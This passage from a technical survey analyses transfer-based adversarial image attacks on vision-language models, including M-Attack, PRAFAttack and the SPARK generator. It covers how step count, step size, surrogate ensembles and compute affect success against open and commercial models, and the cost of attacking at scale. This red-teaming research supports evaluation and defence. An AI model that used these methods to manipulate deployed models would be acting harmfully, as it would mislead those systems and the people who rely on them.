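An attacker who cannot enlarge the perturbation can still run more optimisation steps, but researchers disagree about whether this improves transfer. Some argue that a long run overfits the perturbation to the surrogates and so harms transfer. Others argue that researchers usually stop targeted attacks too early.

### The case against long runs

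*Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) makes the overfitting argument about smaller models that match images to captions. It examines SGA, an untargeted attack that alters the picture and one word of its caption. At each step, SGA resizes the current altered image to several sizes and combines the gradients, so that the perturbation does not depend on a single view.

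With ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA stopped ALBEF itself from ranking a correct caption first in 99.9% of cases. The rate was 88% on the closely related TCL, but only 37% and 40% on two CLIP models. Without the resizing, the rates on TCL and the two CLIP models fell to 70%, 31% and 32%, so the more varied views helped transfer.

Gao and colleagues blame the remaining gap on overfitting. All the resized copies come from an image that the surrogate's own gradients have shaped, and only the original picture is free of that influence. Their attack therefore takes samples from the triangle between three images:

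sample = β · original + γ · previous image + η · current image, with β + γ + η = 1

For each sample, the program computes a possible update. It keeps the sample whose update moves the current image furthest from the caption, then computes the actual step from resized copies of that sample.

The argument concerns the path of the optimisation, but the attacks ran for only ten steps, so they provide little evidence about the effect of running longer. An attack would perform better on the surrogate than on the victim even if it stopped at the best step for transfer. To show that long runs reduce transfer, an experiment would have to show that success on the victim falls while the score on the surrogate keeps rising.

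Wang and colleagues argue that, in targeted attacks, matching a full-resolution target from the first step traps the optimisation in fine detail that matters only to the surrogate. PRAFAttack therefore starts with a coarse version of the target. In their tests, three stages of increasing resolution worked better than one, two, four or five.

One of their results fits this explanation poorly. PRAFAttack shrinks and enlarges the target by copying the nearest pixel, which leaves hard-edged blocks. Smoother resizing methods remove those edges and some fine detail, but they lowered the success rate. Wang and colleagues say this is because blurring damages the outlines that the attack needs. That may be right, but it means that removing fine detail does not help in itself.

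Better evidence that perturbations can overfit to surrogates comes from a trained generator rather than a longer run. Shahgir and colleagues built two versions of SPARK, a generator that refines a perturbation in four passes. One version used the same network weights in every pass, and the other had separate weights for each, which made it four times as large. The larger version reached a lower loss on the surrogates, even for image pairs it had not trained on. But it succeeded against the victim models on 50.8% of pairs, compared with 53.4% for the smaller version, and it also did slightly worse on the other two image collections.

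### The case for long runs

In *On Success and Simplicity* (2021), a study of attacks on image classifiers, Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson took the opposite view. They argued that targeted transfer had looked so difficult mainly because researchers ran the attacks for too few steps, and found that simple attacks transferred surprisingly well when run for hundreds of steps.

Zhao, Liu and Larson also changed the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the target label's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the surrogate assigns to that label. As p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero, so later steps push less toward the target. They instead maximised the score itself, whose gradient does not shrink in this way.

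The two sides disagree partly because they were describing different tasks. Ten steps may be plenty for SGA, which is untargeted, but far too few for a targeted attack that has to make a model label a dog as a birthday cake.

### What the current curves show

Four sets of measurements show how success changes with the number of steps in attacks on current vision-language models.

| Attack | Type | Epsilon | Steps tested | Change in success on the victims |
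|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA and earlier attacks | Untargeted | 8 | Up to 100 | Rises, then levels off |
| M-Attack | Targeted | 16 | 100 to 500 | Much lower at 100 and 200 |
| M-Attack-V2 | Targeted | 16 | 100 to 500 | Roughly stable |
| PRAFAttack, three surrogates | Targeted | 16 | Up to 600 | 61.6% at 300, 66.8% at 600 |

The untargeted attacks level off first. *Grounding-Driven Attack* tested different step counts on InternVL and found that the earlier attacks gained almost nothing after 40 steps, while its own method, GDA, kept improving slowly up to 100. The paper uses 100 steps in its main experiments so that stopping early doesn't disadvantage any attack.

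For M-Attack, 100 or 200 steps are too few. M-Attack-V2 did better with 100 steps than M-Attack did with 500 on all six commercial victim models that Zhao and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the steadier direction of its updates, though each update also averages over ten crops.

The strongest evidence for running longer than the usual 300 steps comes from PRAFAttack. Shahgir and colleagues report its results at 300 and 600 steps on 3,000 image pairs, combining their three image collections:

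| Victim | 300 steps | 600 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 62.6% | 70.0% | 7.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 56.2% | 63.5% | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 56.7% | 63.6% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 59.9% | 66.5% | 6.7 |
| Phi-4 | 38.5% | 45.2% | 6.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 52.8% | 57.2% | 4.4 |

All six gains are too large to be sampling error with this many pairs. If the second 300 steps had mainly overfitted the perturbations to the surrogates, success should have stopped rising or fallen on at least some of these victim models.

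PRAFAttack divides every run into three equal stages, one for each target resolution, so increasing the run from 300 to 600 steps gives each resolution 200 steps instead of 100. The gain could come from the extra steps on coarse targets as well as from the extra steps at full resolution.

With epsilon 8, the same doubling added only 2.5 to 3.3 points, depending on the image collection.

Shahgir and colleagues say diminishing returns start at around 300 steps, and cite PRAFAttack as an attack that still improves after 1,000. The evidence for the second claim is thin. It comes from a sweep by Wang and colleagues on 100 pairs and four open victim models, where the standard 300-step attack already succeeded about 94% of the time, so more steps could raise the success rate by only about 6 percentage points.

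PRAFAttack benefits more from extra optimisation steps than some other attacks do. When Shahgir and colleagues started the attacks from SPARK's perturbations instead of random noise, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 levelled off fairly quickly, while PRAFAttack continued to improve.

None of these experiments shows a sustained fall in success as the run gets longer. That counts against the strong form of the overfitting argument, at least for runs of up to 600 steps. Longer runs could still overfit on individual images without lowering the average. If doubling the steps turned 12% of all pairs from failures into successes and 5% from successes into failures, the success rate would still rise by 7 points.

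### How step size changes the picture

The number of steps is hard to interpret without the step size, alpha. Zhao and colleagues tested four step sizes, each with 300 steps and an epsilon of 16. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Alpha | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.25 | 27% | 29% | 31% | 67% | 46% |
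| M-Attack | 0.5 | 36% | 32% | 41% | 89% | 71% |
| M-Attack | 1 | 35% | 31% | 21% | 96% | 87% |
| M-Attack | 1.275 | 37% | 34% | 39% | 94% | 86% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.25 | 64% | 66% | 75% | 99% | 90% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.5 | 68% | 69% | 79% | 99% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 1 | 70% | 72% | 75% | 98% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 1.275 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Raising M-Attack's step size (alpha) from 0.25 to 1 added 29 points against Grok and 41 against Gemini, but the differences on the GPT-6 models were small or erratic. M-Attack-V2 hardly depends on step size by this measure.

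A simple illustration shows why a small step can hold M-Attack back. M-Attack's successive gradients are almost unrelated, so suppose that each update moves a pixel value up or down at random. Most of the moves cancel out, and after n steps the typical distance from the starting value is

drift ≈ α · √n

Over 300 steps, a pixel would move about 4 levels at a step size (alpha) of 0.25 and about 17 at a step size of 1, compared with a limit of 16. The run therefore ends with the pixel only about a quarter of the way to the limit at the smaller step size, while the larger one gives it time to get there.

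If this is right, M-Attack with a very small step should perform like M-Attack with a smaller budget, and it does against two victim models, Gemini and Grok. With a step size (alpha) of 0.25 and a budget (epsilon) of 16, it succeeded on 46% of images against Gemini and 67% against Grok. In the budget test, which used the normal step size and an epsilon of 8, the rates were 47% and 75%.

By the same formula, a pixel moving at random needs about (ε/α)² steps to drift as far as the limit ε, which is 256 steps at α = 1 and 4,096 at α = 0.25. A pixel pushed in the same direction every time needs only ε/α steps, or 16 and 64. Making the step size four times smaller therefore requires 16 times as many steps when the movement is random and four times as many when its direction is constant.

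### Why M-Attack-V2 depends less on step size

In M-Attack-V2, the cosine similarity between successive gradients is about 0.2. If this similarity comes from a component that all gradients in the run share, that component makes up √0.2, or about 45%, of each gradient's length. With Adam's scaling, it would move a typical pixel by about 0.45 · α per step. Even at α = 0.25, the pixel would move 16 levels in about 140 steps, well within a 300-step run.

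Momentum alone would not remove the dependence on step size, because with unrelated gradients the total drift would still be about α · √n. The gradients have to point in similar directions for the dependence to disappear.

The gradients also have to point in a direction that affects other models. AttackVLM does not crop its images at random, so its gradients don't vary for that reason, yet its success stayed near zero at every step size tested in the M-Attack paper. A steady direction lets an attack use its perturbation budget in fewer steps, but it doesn't ensure that the perturbation will transfer.

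Step size also had a smaller effect on M-Attack-V2 that its flat success rates don't show, partly because those rates were already near their maximum on Grok and Gemini. As alpha increased from 0.25 to 1.275, the share of descriptions containing every target keyword rose from 38% to 51% on Grok and from 36% to 49% on Gemini. For M-Attack, the share rose from 13% to 42% on Grok and from 9% to 36% on Gemini. A larger step therefore seems to have improved the match for both attacks, but M-Attack gained more than twice as many percentage points.

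### Why a fixed step size limits long runs

The random-walk illustration also suggests a reason for diminishing returns other than overfitting. Once pixels start to reach the perturbation limit, clipping discards part of what earlier steps contributed. The perturbation then mostly reflects recent gradients, and further steps replace old information instead of adding to it.

This should begin to matter after roughly (ε/α)² steps. For targeted attacks with ε = 16 and α = 1, that is 256 steps, close to the 300 at which Shahgir and colleagues see diminishing returns. For the earlier attacks in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, with ε = 8 and α = 1, it is 64 steps, and their curves flattened after about 40. The agreement could be a coincidence, since untargeted attacks are easier and would probably level off sooner anyway.

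A slightly less random example shows what this means for step size. Suppose that 51% of updates push a pixel in the direction that helps the attack on the victim, and 49% push it the other way. Under the usual clipping at epsilon 16, the average movement in the helpful direction would be:

| Alpha | After 300 steps | After a very long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 levels | 10 levels |
| 1 | 2.9 levels | 3.5 levels |

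The larger step size does better at 300 steps because it uses the perturbation budget sooner. Over many thousands of steps, the smaller step size does much better, because the pixel reaches the limit by chance less often and the slight majority of helpful updates has time to add up. The calculation assumes that 51% of updates are helpful throughout, whereas real gradients change as the image does.

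On this account, an attack with a fixed, fairly large step size would level off even if its surrogates matched the victim perfectly. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the step size is too large for the later part of the run, so it is not evidence of overfitting. Machine-learning optimisers commonly avoid this problem by reducing the step size during the run.

The published sweeps can't show whether small steps eventually overtake large ones, because they vary one setting at a time. Zhao and colleagues varied step size at 300 steps and, separately, the number of steps. Running M-Attack at several step sizes for 300, 1,000 and 5,000 steps would test this.

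Researchers could test for overfitting by recording the similarity to the target at regular intervals, both on the surrogates and on several open encoders left out of the ensemble. If similarity kept rising on the surrogates but fell on the other encoders, the run would be overfitting. If it levelled off on both, the step size or the perturbation budget would be the more likely limit.

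## What attacks cost and which extra computation pays

An attacker can use extra computation to run more optimisation steps, average over more crops, add surrogates, or train a network that produces perturbations directly. The computation needed to alter one image ranges from a fraction of a unit to more than a thousand units, and the most compute-intensive attacks are not the most successful.

### The cost formula

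Most of the work in a transfer attack consists of running images through the surrogate encoders. A forward pass computes an image's embedding, and a backward pass then computes the gradient. For S steps, K crops per step and M surrogates, the total is

cost ≈ S · K · [ (F₁ + B₁) + … + (F_M + B_M) ]

where Fᵢ and Bᵢ are the costs of one forward and one backward pass through surrogate i. The usual unit is the TFLOP, one trillion arithmetic operations. Here it measures the total amount of work, not operations per second.

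In the attack comparison by Shahgir and colleagues, a forward pass through the three encoders takes 0.090 TFLOPs and a backward pass takes about the same. With one crop per step, 300 steps should therefore take 300 × 0.180 = 54 TFLOPs. Their full counts per image are 56.1 TFLOPs for MPCAttack and 57.0 for PRAFAttack, so this estimate is only a few percent low.

Zhao and colleagues assume instead that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. That ratio is usual in training, which computes gradients for the network's weights as well as its input. An attack changes only the input, so the lower estimate fits better.

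Surrogates also differ in how much compute they need. Zhao and colleagues approximate the compute for a forward pass through one transformer layer as 12Nd² + 4N²d, where N is the number of patches and d is the length of the vector that represents each patch. A 224-pixel image has 196 patches of 16 pixels or 49 of 32 pixels, so a patch-32 encoder needs about a quarter as much compute as a patch-16 encoder of the same width and depth.

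### Why equal steps are not equal cost

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, an M-Attack step takes as much computation as 3 forward passes through the surrogates, and an M-Attack-V2 step takes as much as K(3 + P) passes, where K is the number of crops and P is the number of auxiliary images. With ten crops and two auxiliary images, an M-Attack-V2 step is equivalent to 50 forward passes, or about 17 M-Attack steps. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, but those 100 steps took as much computation as nearly 1,700 M-Attack steps.

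The factor of 17 applies if the program encodes the auxiliary images again for every crop. But all ten crops in a step share the same altered targets, so the program could encode each target once. An M-Attack step would then take as much compute as 3 forward passes (two for the source crop's forward and backward passes, one for the target), and an M-Attack-V2 step would take as much as 23. Even then, 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 would take as much compute as about 770 steps of M-Attack.

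Shahgir and colleagues put M-Attack-V2 at 1,366 TFLOPs per image with their three encoders, 24 times as much computation as PRAFAttack. The formula gives a similar figure, 1,350, if the program encodes all three targets again for every crop. Encoding them once per step would lower the total to about 620, still 11 times as much as PRAFAttack. Yet PRAFAttack succeeded more often in their main test.

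PRAFAttack's advantage requires little extra computation. An encoder computes its middle layers on the way to the final embedding, so matching those layers doesn't require another pass through the encoder. PRAFAttack used only 0.9 TFLOPs more than MPCAttack, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

### Why runtimes can mislead

Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 with two crops takes 24.1 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 22.0 for M-Attack. Their main results use ten crops, but the two-crop version still beat M-Attack by 6 points on GPT-4o and 13 on Claude 3.7.

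Even two crops require more than three times M-Attack's computation by the paper's formula. Running time rose by only 9% because a graphics card can process independent crops at the same time, and probably because part of the running time doesn't depend on the crops. If time rose linearly with computation, ten crops would take about 36 seconds. SSA-CWA took 546 seconds because each step contains a series of smaller updates that must run one after another.

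Wang and colleagues timed the attacks on A100 data-centre cards, using each method's default settings:

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| MPCAttack | 85 |
| M-Attack | 105 |
| PRAFAttack | 109 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 140 |
| FOA-Attack | 245 |

M-Attack took almost five times as long here as in Zhao and colleagues' test. MPCAttack, with five surrogates, finished sooner than M-Attack with three, although running the same number of steps through more encoders requires more arithmetic. Differences in software and batching probably explain much of this. FOA-Attack is slow because it runs a separate patch-matching algorithm, which the compute formula leaves out.

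*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on text attacks against language models, recommends counting operations because hardware and batching can change running time by orders of magnitude without changing the work an attack requires. However, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing operation counts across different models, because the counts depend on the vision encoder, the image resolution and the number of patches. The fairest comparison of transfer attack methods therefore uses the same surrogates.

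### More steps, more encoders or more crops

Shahgir and colleagues tested two ways of adding compute to PRAFAttack, starting from three encoders and 300 steps. Doubling the steps raised success by 5.2 points and used 57 more TFLOPs. Moving to five encoders raised it by 11.0 points and used 836 more TFLOPs.

The five-encoder set needs almost 16 times as much computation per step as the smaller set because two of its encoders, CLIP G/14 and InternVL3's, are larger and account for about 94% of the computation. The other three are the same size as those in the smaller set.

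The extra steps raised the success rate about seven times as much per TFLOP as the extra encoders did. But each further doubling of the steps will probably add less, so more steps might not replace the extra encoders. The five-encoder attack used 893 TFLOPs, enough for about 4,700 steps with three encoders, or roughly four doublings. If each doubling added half as much as the one before, success would reach about 71%, close to the 72.6% achieved with five encoders. If the gains shrank faster, the extra encoders would be the better choice. Nobody has published a run that long with this much compute, so it isn't known which works better.

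The evidence that extra crops help is weaker. Raising the number of crops in M-Attack-V2 from 5 to 40 multiplies its computation by eight, which would add about 4,800 TFLOPs per image with the three encoders in the compute comparison. Zhao and colleagues measured gains of 8 to 10 points from this change on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but these gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

### AnyAttack

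The attacks above optimise a new perturbation for every pair of images. An amortised attack instead trains a generator once, which takes considerable compute, and then uses it to perturb new images without further optimisation.

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is the earlier of the two amortised attacks in these comparisons. It uses CLIP ViT-B/32 to turn the target image into an embedding, and a second network, the decoder, turns that embedding into a perturbation. Training adds each perturbation to an unrelated picture. The loss falls when CLIP matches the altered picture to its own target more closely than to the other targets in the batch, so training needs no labels.

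Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder for 520,000 steps with 1,800 images per step, or about 936 million images counting repeats. They then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets, with two more encoders as surrogates. In a test of whether a model accepted the target's caption as a description of the altered picture, adding those two encoders raised the success rate from 17.5% to 44.8%. Attacking an image later takes no extra computation, because the added encoders are used only in training.

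Generating an AnyAttack perturbation takes only 0.013 TFLOPs. The decoder does not take the source image as input, so it produces the same perturbation for a given target whatever the source image. This saves computation, but the perturbation cannot adapt to the source image, which may be one reason people spotted AnyAttack's images so easily.

Published success rates for AnyAttack vary widely. The AnyAttack paper reported 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini, counting an image as a success if the model rated the target's caption even partly relevant. Zhao and colleagues measured 19 to 49% on newer commercial models with a judge threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, Wang and colleagues found at most 3% on any victim model, and Shahgir and colleagues found 0.4% in their main test.

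The stricter threshold explains only part of the gap. On GPT-4o, AnyAttack scored 8.2% at a threshold of 0.5 when Li and colleagues tested it alongside M-Attack, but 0.9% when Wang and colleagues tested it. The two groups may have used different versions of the generator or fine-tuned it differently, so AnyAttack's low scores are weak evidence about amortised attacks in general.

### How SPARK produces a perturbation

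SPARK, Shahgir and colleagues' amortised attack, differs from AnyAttack in two main ways. Its generator sees the source image as well as the target, and it refines the perturbation over several passes:

1. Three surrogate encoders compute embeddings of the target, which the program joins into one vector, z.
2. The program draws a random perturbation within the budget.
3. The generator, G, receives the source image x, the vector z, the current perturbation and the number of the pass, k. It predicts how the perturbation should change.
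4. The program applies the change and runs the same network again, for four passes by default.

The program stores the perturbation as a set of unrestricted numbers, h, and converts them into pixel changes, δ:

h ← h + G( x, z, tanh(h), k )

δ = ε · tanh(h)

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no pixel change can exceed epsilon. SPARK needs no gradients after training. Encoding the target takes 0.090 TFLOPs and each pass takes about 0.071, so four passes bring the total to 0.37 TFLOPs.

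Success rose from 42.2% with one pass to 47.7% with two, 53.4% with four and 54.9% with six, with a separate generator trained for each number of passes. Repeated refinement seems to matter more than the amount of computation, because a wider network that used about as much computation in a single pass reached only 43.7%. Running the four-pass generator for up to 24 passes without retraining added only about one percentage point.

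### How well SPARK works on unfamiliar images

SPARK's success depends heavily on how closely the test images resemble its training images. The table compares SPARK with the gradient-based attacks, which ran for 300 steps with the same three encoders.

| Attack | TFLOPs per image | ImageNet, training classes | ImageNet, other classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone | 0.37 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
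| MPCAttack | 56.1 | 48.5% | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 1,366 | 50.5% | 49.7% | 30.7% |
| PRAFAttack | 57.0 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |

On new pictures from its training classes, SPARK beat MPCAttack with about 150 times less computation, but it did worse than all three gradient-based attacks on the other two collections.

The training data may explain much of the drop. Shahgir and colleagues used 50,400 image pairs from 800 ImageNet classes and always paired each source class with the same target class. The generator could therefore learn 800 class-to-class conversions, which is easier than learning to make any image resemble any other. Training it on randomly paired classes would show how much the fixed pairing matters.

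### SPARK as a starting point

SPARK is more useful when a gradient-based attack starts from its perturbation instead of random noise. PRAFAttack reached 63.4% with 50 steps from SPARK's perturbation and 61.6% with 300 steps from random noise. The difference is small enough to treat as a tie, but the shorter attack takes about 10 TFLOPs instead of 57.

At the full 300 steps, the SPARK start raised average success by 7.4 points for PRAFAttack, 11.4 for MPCAttack and 15.3 for M-Attack-V2. Shahgir and colleagues trained the generator with PRAFAttack's loss, so the gains on the other two attacks show that its perturbations are useful for other losses too. The SPARK start also helped on unfamiliar images, raising PRAFAttack's success on ObjectNet from 43.0% to 52.0%. SPARK alone succeeded on only a fifth of the ObjectNet pairs, so perturbations that fail as attacks can evidently still be useful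 starting points.

The table below compares this option with extra steps and extra encoders. Success rates are averages over six open models on new images from the classes SPARK was trained on, and the compute figures exclude SPARK's training.

| Version of PRAFAttack | Extra TFLOPs per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three encoders, 300 steps | – | 61.6% |
| The same, 600 steps | 57 | 66.8% |
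| The same, 300 steps from SPARK | 0.4 | 69.0% |
| The same, 600 steps from SPARK | 57 | 70.2% |
| Five encoders, 300 steps | 836 | 72.6% |
| Five encoders, 300 steps from SPARK | 837 | 76.2% |

SPARK's advantage over a random start was 3.4 points at 600 steps, less than half its advantage at 300. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be a head start that a longer run from a random start can partly make up. But 300 steps from SPARK still beat 600 from a random start, with half the compute.

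The attack in the last row used the generator trained with three encoders, without retraining it. The SPARK start also raised success on commercial models, from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon.

### When the training pays for itself

Each training example takes about 1.57 TFLOPs. Four passes through the generator, forward and backward, use 0.85 of this, because training needs gradients for the generator's weights. The surrogate encoders use the other 0.72. Shahgir and colleagues processed about 8.2 million examples, going through their training pairs about 160 times, and measured a total of 13.1 million TFLOPs.

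They calculate how many images an attacker must alter before the savings repay this cost. With five encoders, 100 steps from SPARK matched 300 from a random start, so

break-even = 13,100,000 / (893.3 − 297.8 − 0.37) ≈ 22,000 images

The denominator is the compute saved by running 100 steps plus SPARK instead of 300 steps, about 595 TFLOPs per image.

The break-even point depends strongly on how much compute the original attack used. With three encoders, 50 steps from SPARK work as well as 300, but this saves only about 47 TFLOPs per image, which raises the break-even point to about 278,000 images. A photo service protecting its users' pictures from AI training might process enough images to reach either break-even point, but a researcher testing 1,000 pairs would not.

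Both figures cover one successful training run and exclude failed runs and design experiments. A different perturbation budget would also require new training, since scaling down SPARK's finished perturbations worked badly. But Shahgir and colleagues have released the trained generator, so anyone who can use it unchanged saves computation from the first image.

### What this means for threat models

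A threat model that treats computation as a barrier should specify how many images the attacker wants to alter. For one valuable image, computation is not much of an obstacle. A graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations per second would finish the five-encoder PRAFAttack in about 9 seconds, and even the 109 seconds that Wang and colleagues measured would deter few attackers.

Computing time matters much more at scale. At the same assumed speed, a million five-encoder attacks would occupy one card for about 103 days. SPARK alone would need about an hour, after roughly 36 hours of training. An attacker without enough computing time to alter every picture on a large website with the older methods might be able to do it with a trained generator.

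Speed also matters when the attacker must act while an image is in transit, as in Bouzidi and colleagues' scenario of a compromised image host. A delay of a minute or more could break the service or draw attention, whereas a few forward passes would add little delay.

SPARK alone uses the least compute, but it is much less reliable than the attacks that use more. It did poorly on ObjectNet, and Shahgir and colleagues report no results for it alone on commercial models, so defenders should not assume that mass attacks will succeed as often as carefully optimised ones. However, adding 50 PRAFAttack steps brings the total to only about 10 TFLOPs per image, which means a defence should not rely on strong attacks continuing to need a lot of compute.

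### Testing with a fixed compute budget

Evaluators with limited computation have to choose between stronger attacks and more images. The table shows what 100,000 TFLOPs would allow, based on the computation figures and success rates from Shahgir and colleagues' main test and the margin-of-error formula given earlier. It again excludes the computation needed to train SPARK.

| Attack | Image pairs | Success rate | 95% margin of error |
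|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, three encoders | 73 | 50.5% | ±11.5 points |
| PRAFAttack, five encoders | 112 | 72.6% | ±8.3 points |
| PRAFAttack, three encoders | 1,754 | 61.6% | ±2.3 points |
| PRAFAttack, three encoders, 50 steps from SPARK | about 10,000 | 63.4% | ±0.9 points |

An evaluator comparing two versions of a model needs a narrow margin of error, which favours attacks that use less compute. The five-encoder attack has a wider margin but is better for finding out how vulnerable a model is at worst, because the others would understate the success rate by about 10 points.

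This table omits the calls to the victim model and the judge. Every pair requires a description of the altered image and a judge's score, and a new target also needs its own description. *Risk Under Pressure* counts calls to the target model and the judge among the resources used to attack a language model, and the same method would suit image attacks. When a commercial provider's fees or rate limits allow only a few hundred pairs, the evaluator gains little by saving computation on each image, and the strongest available attack is usually worth the extra computation.
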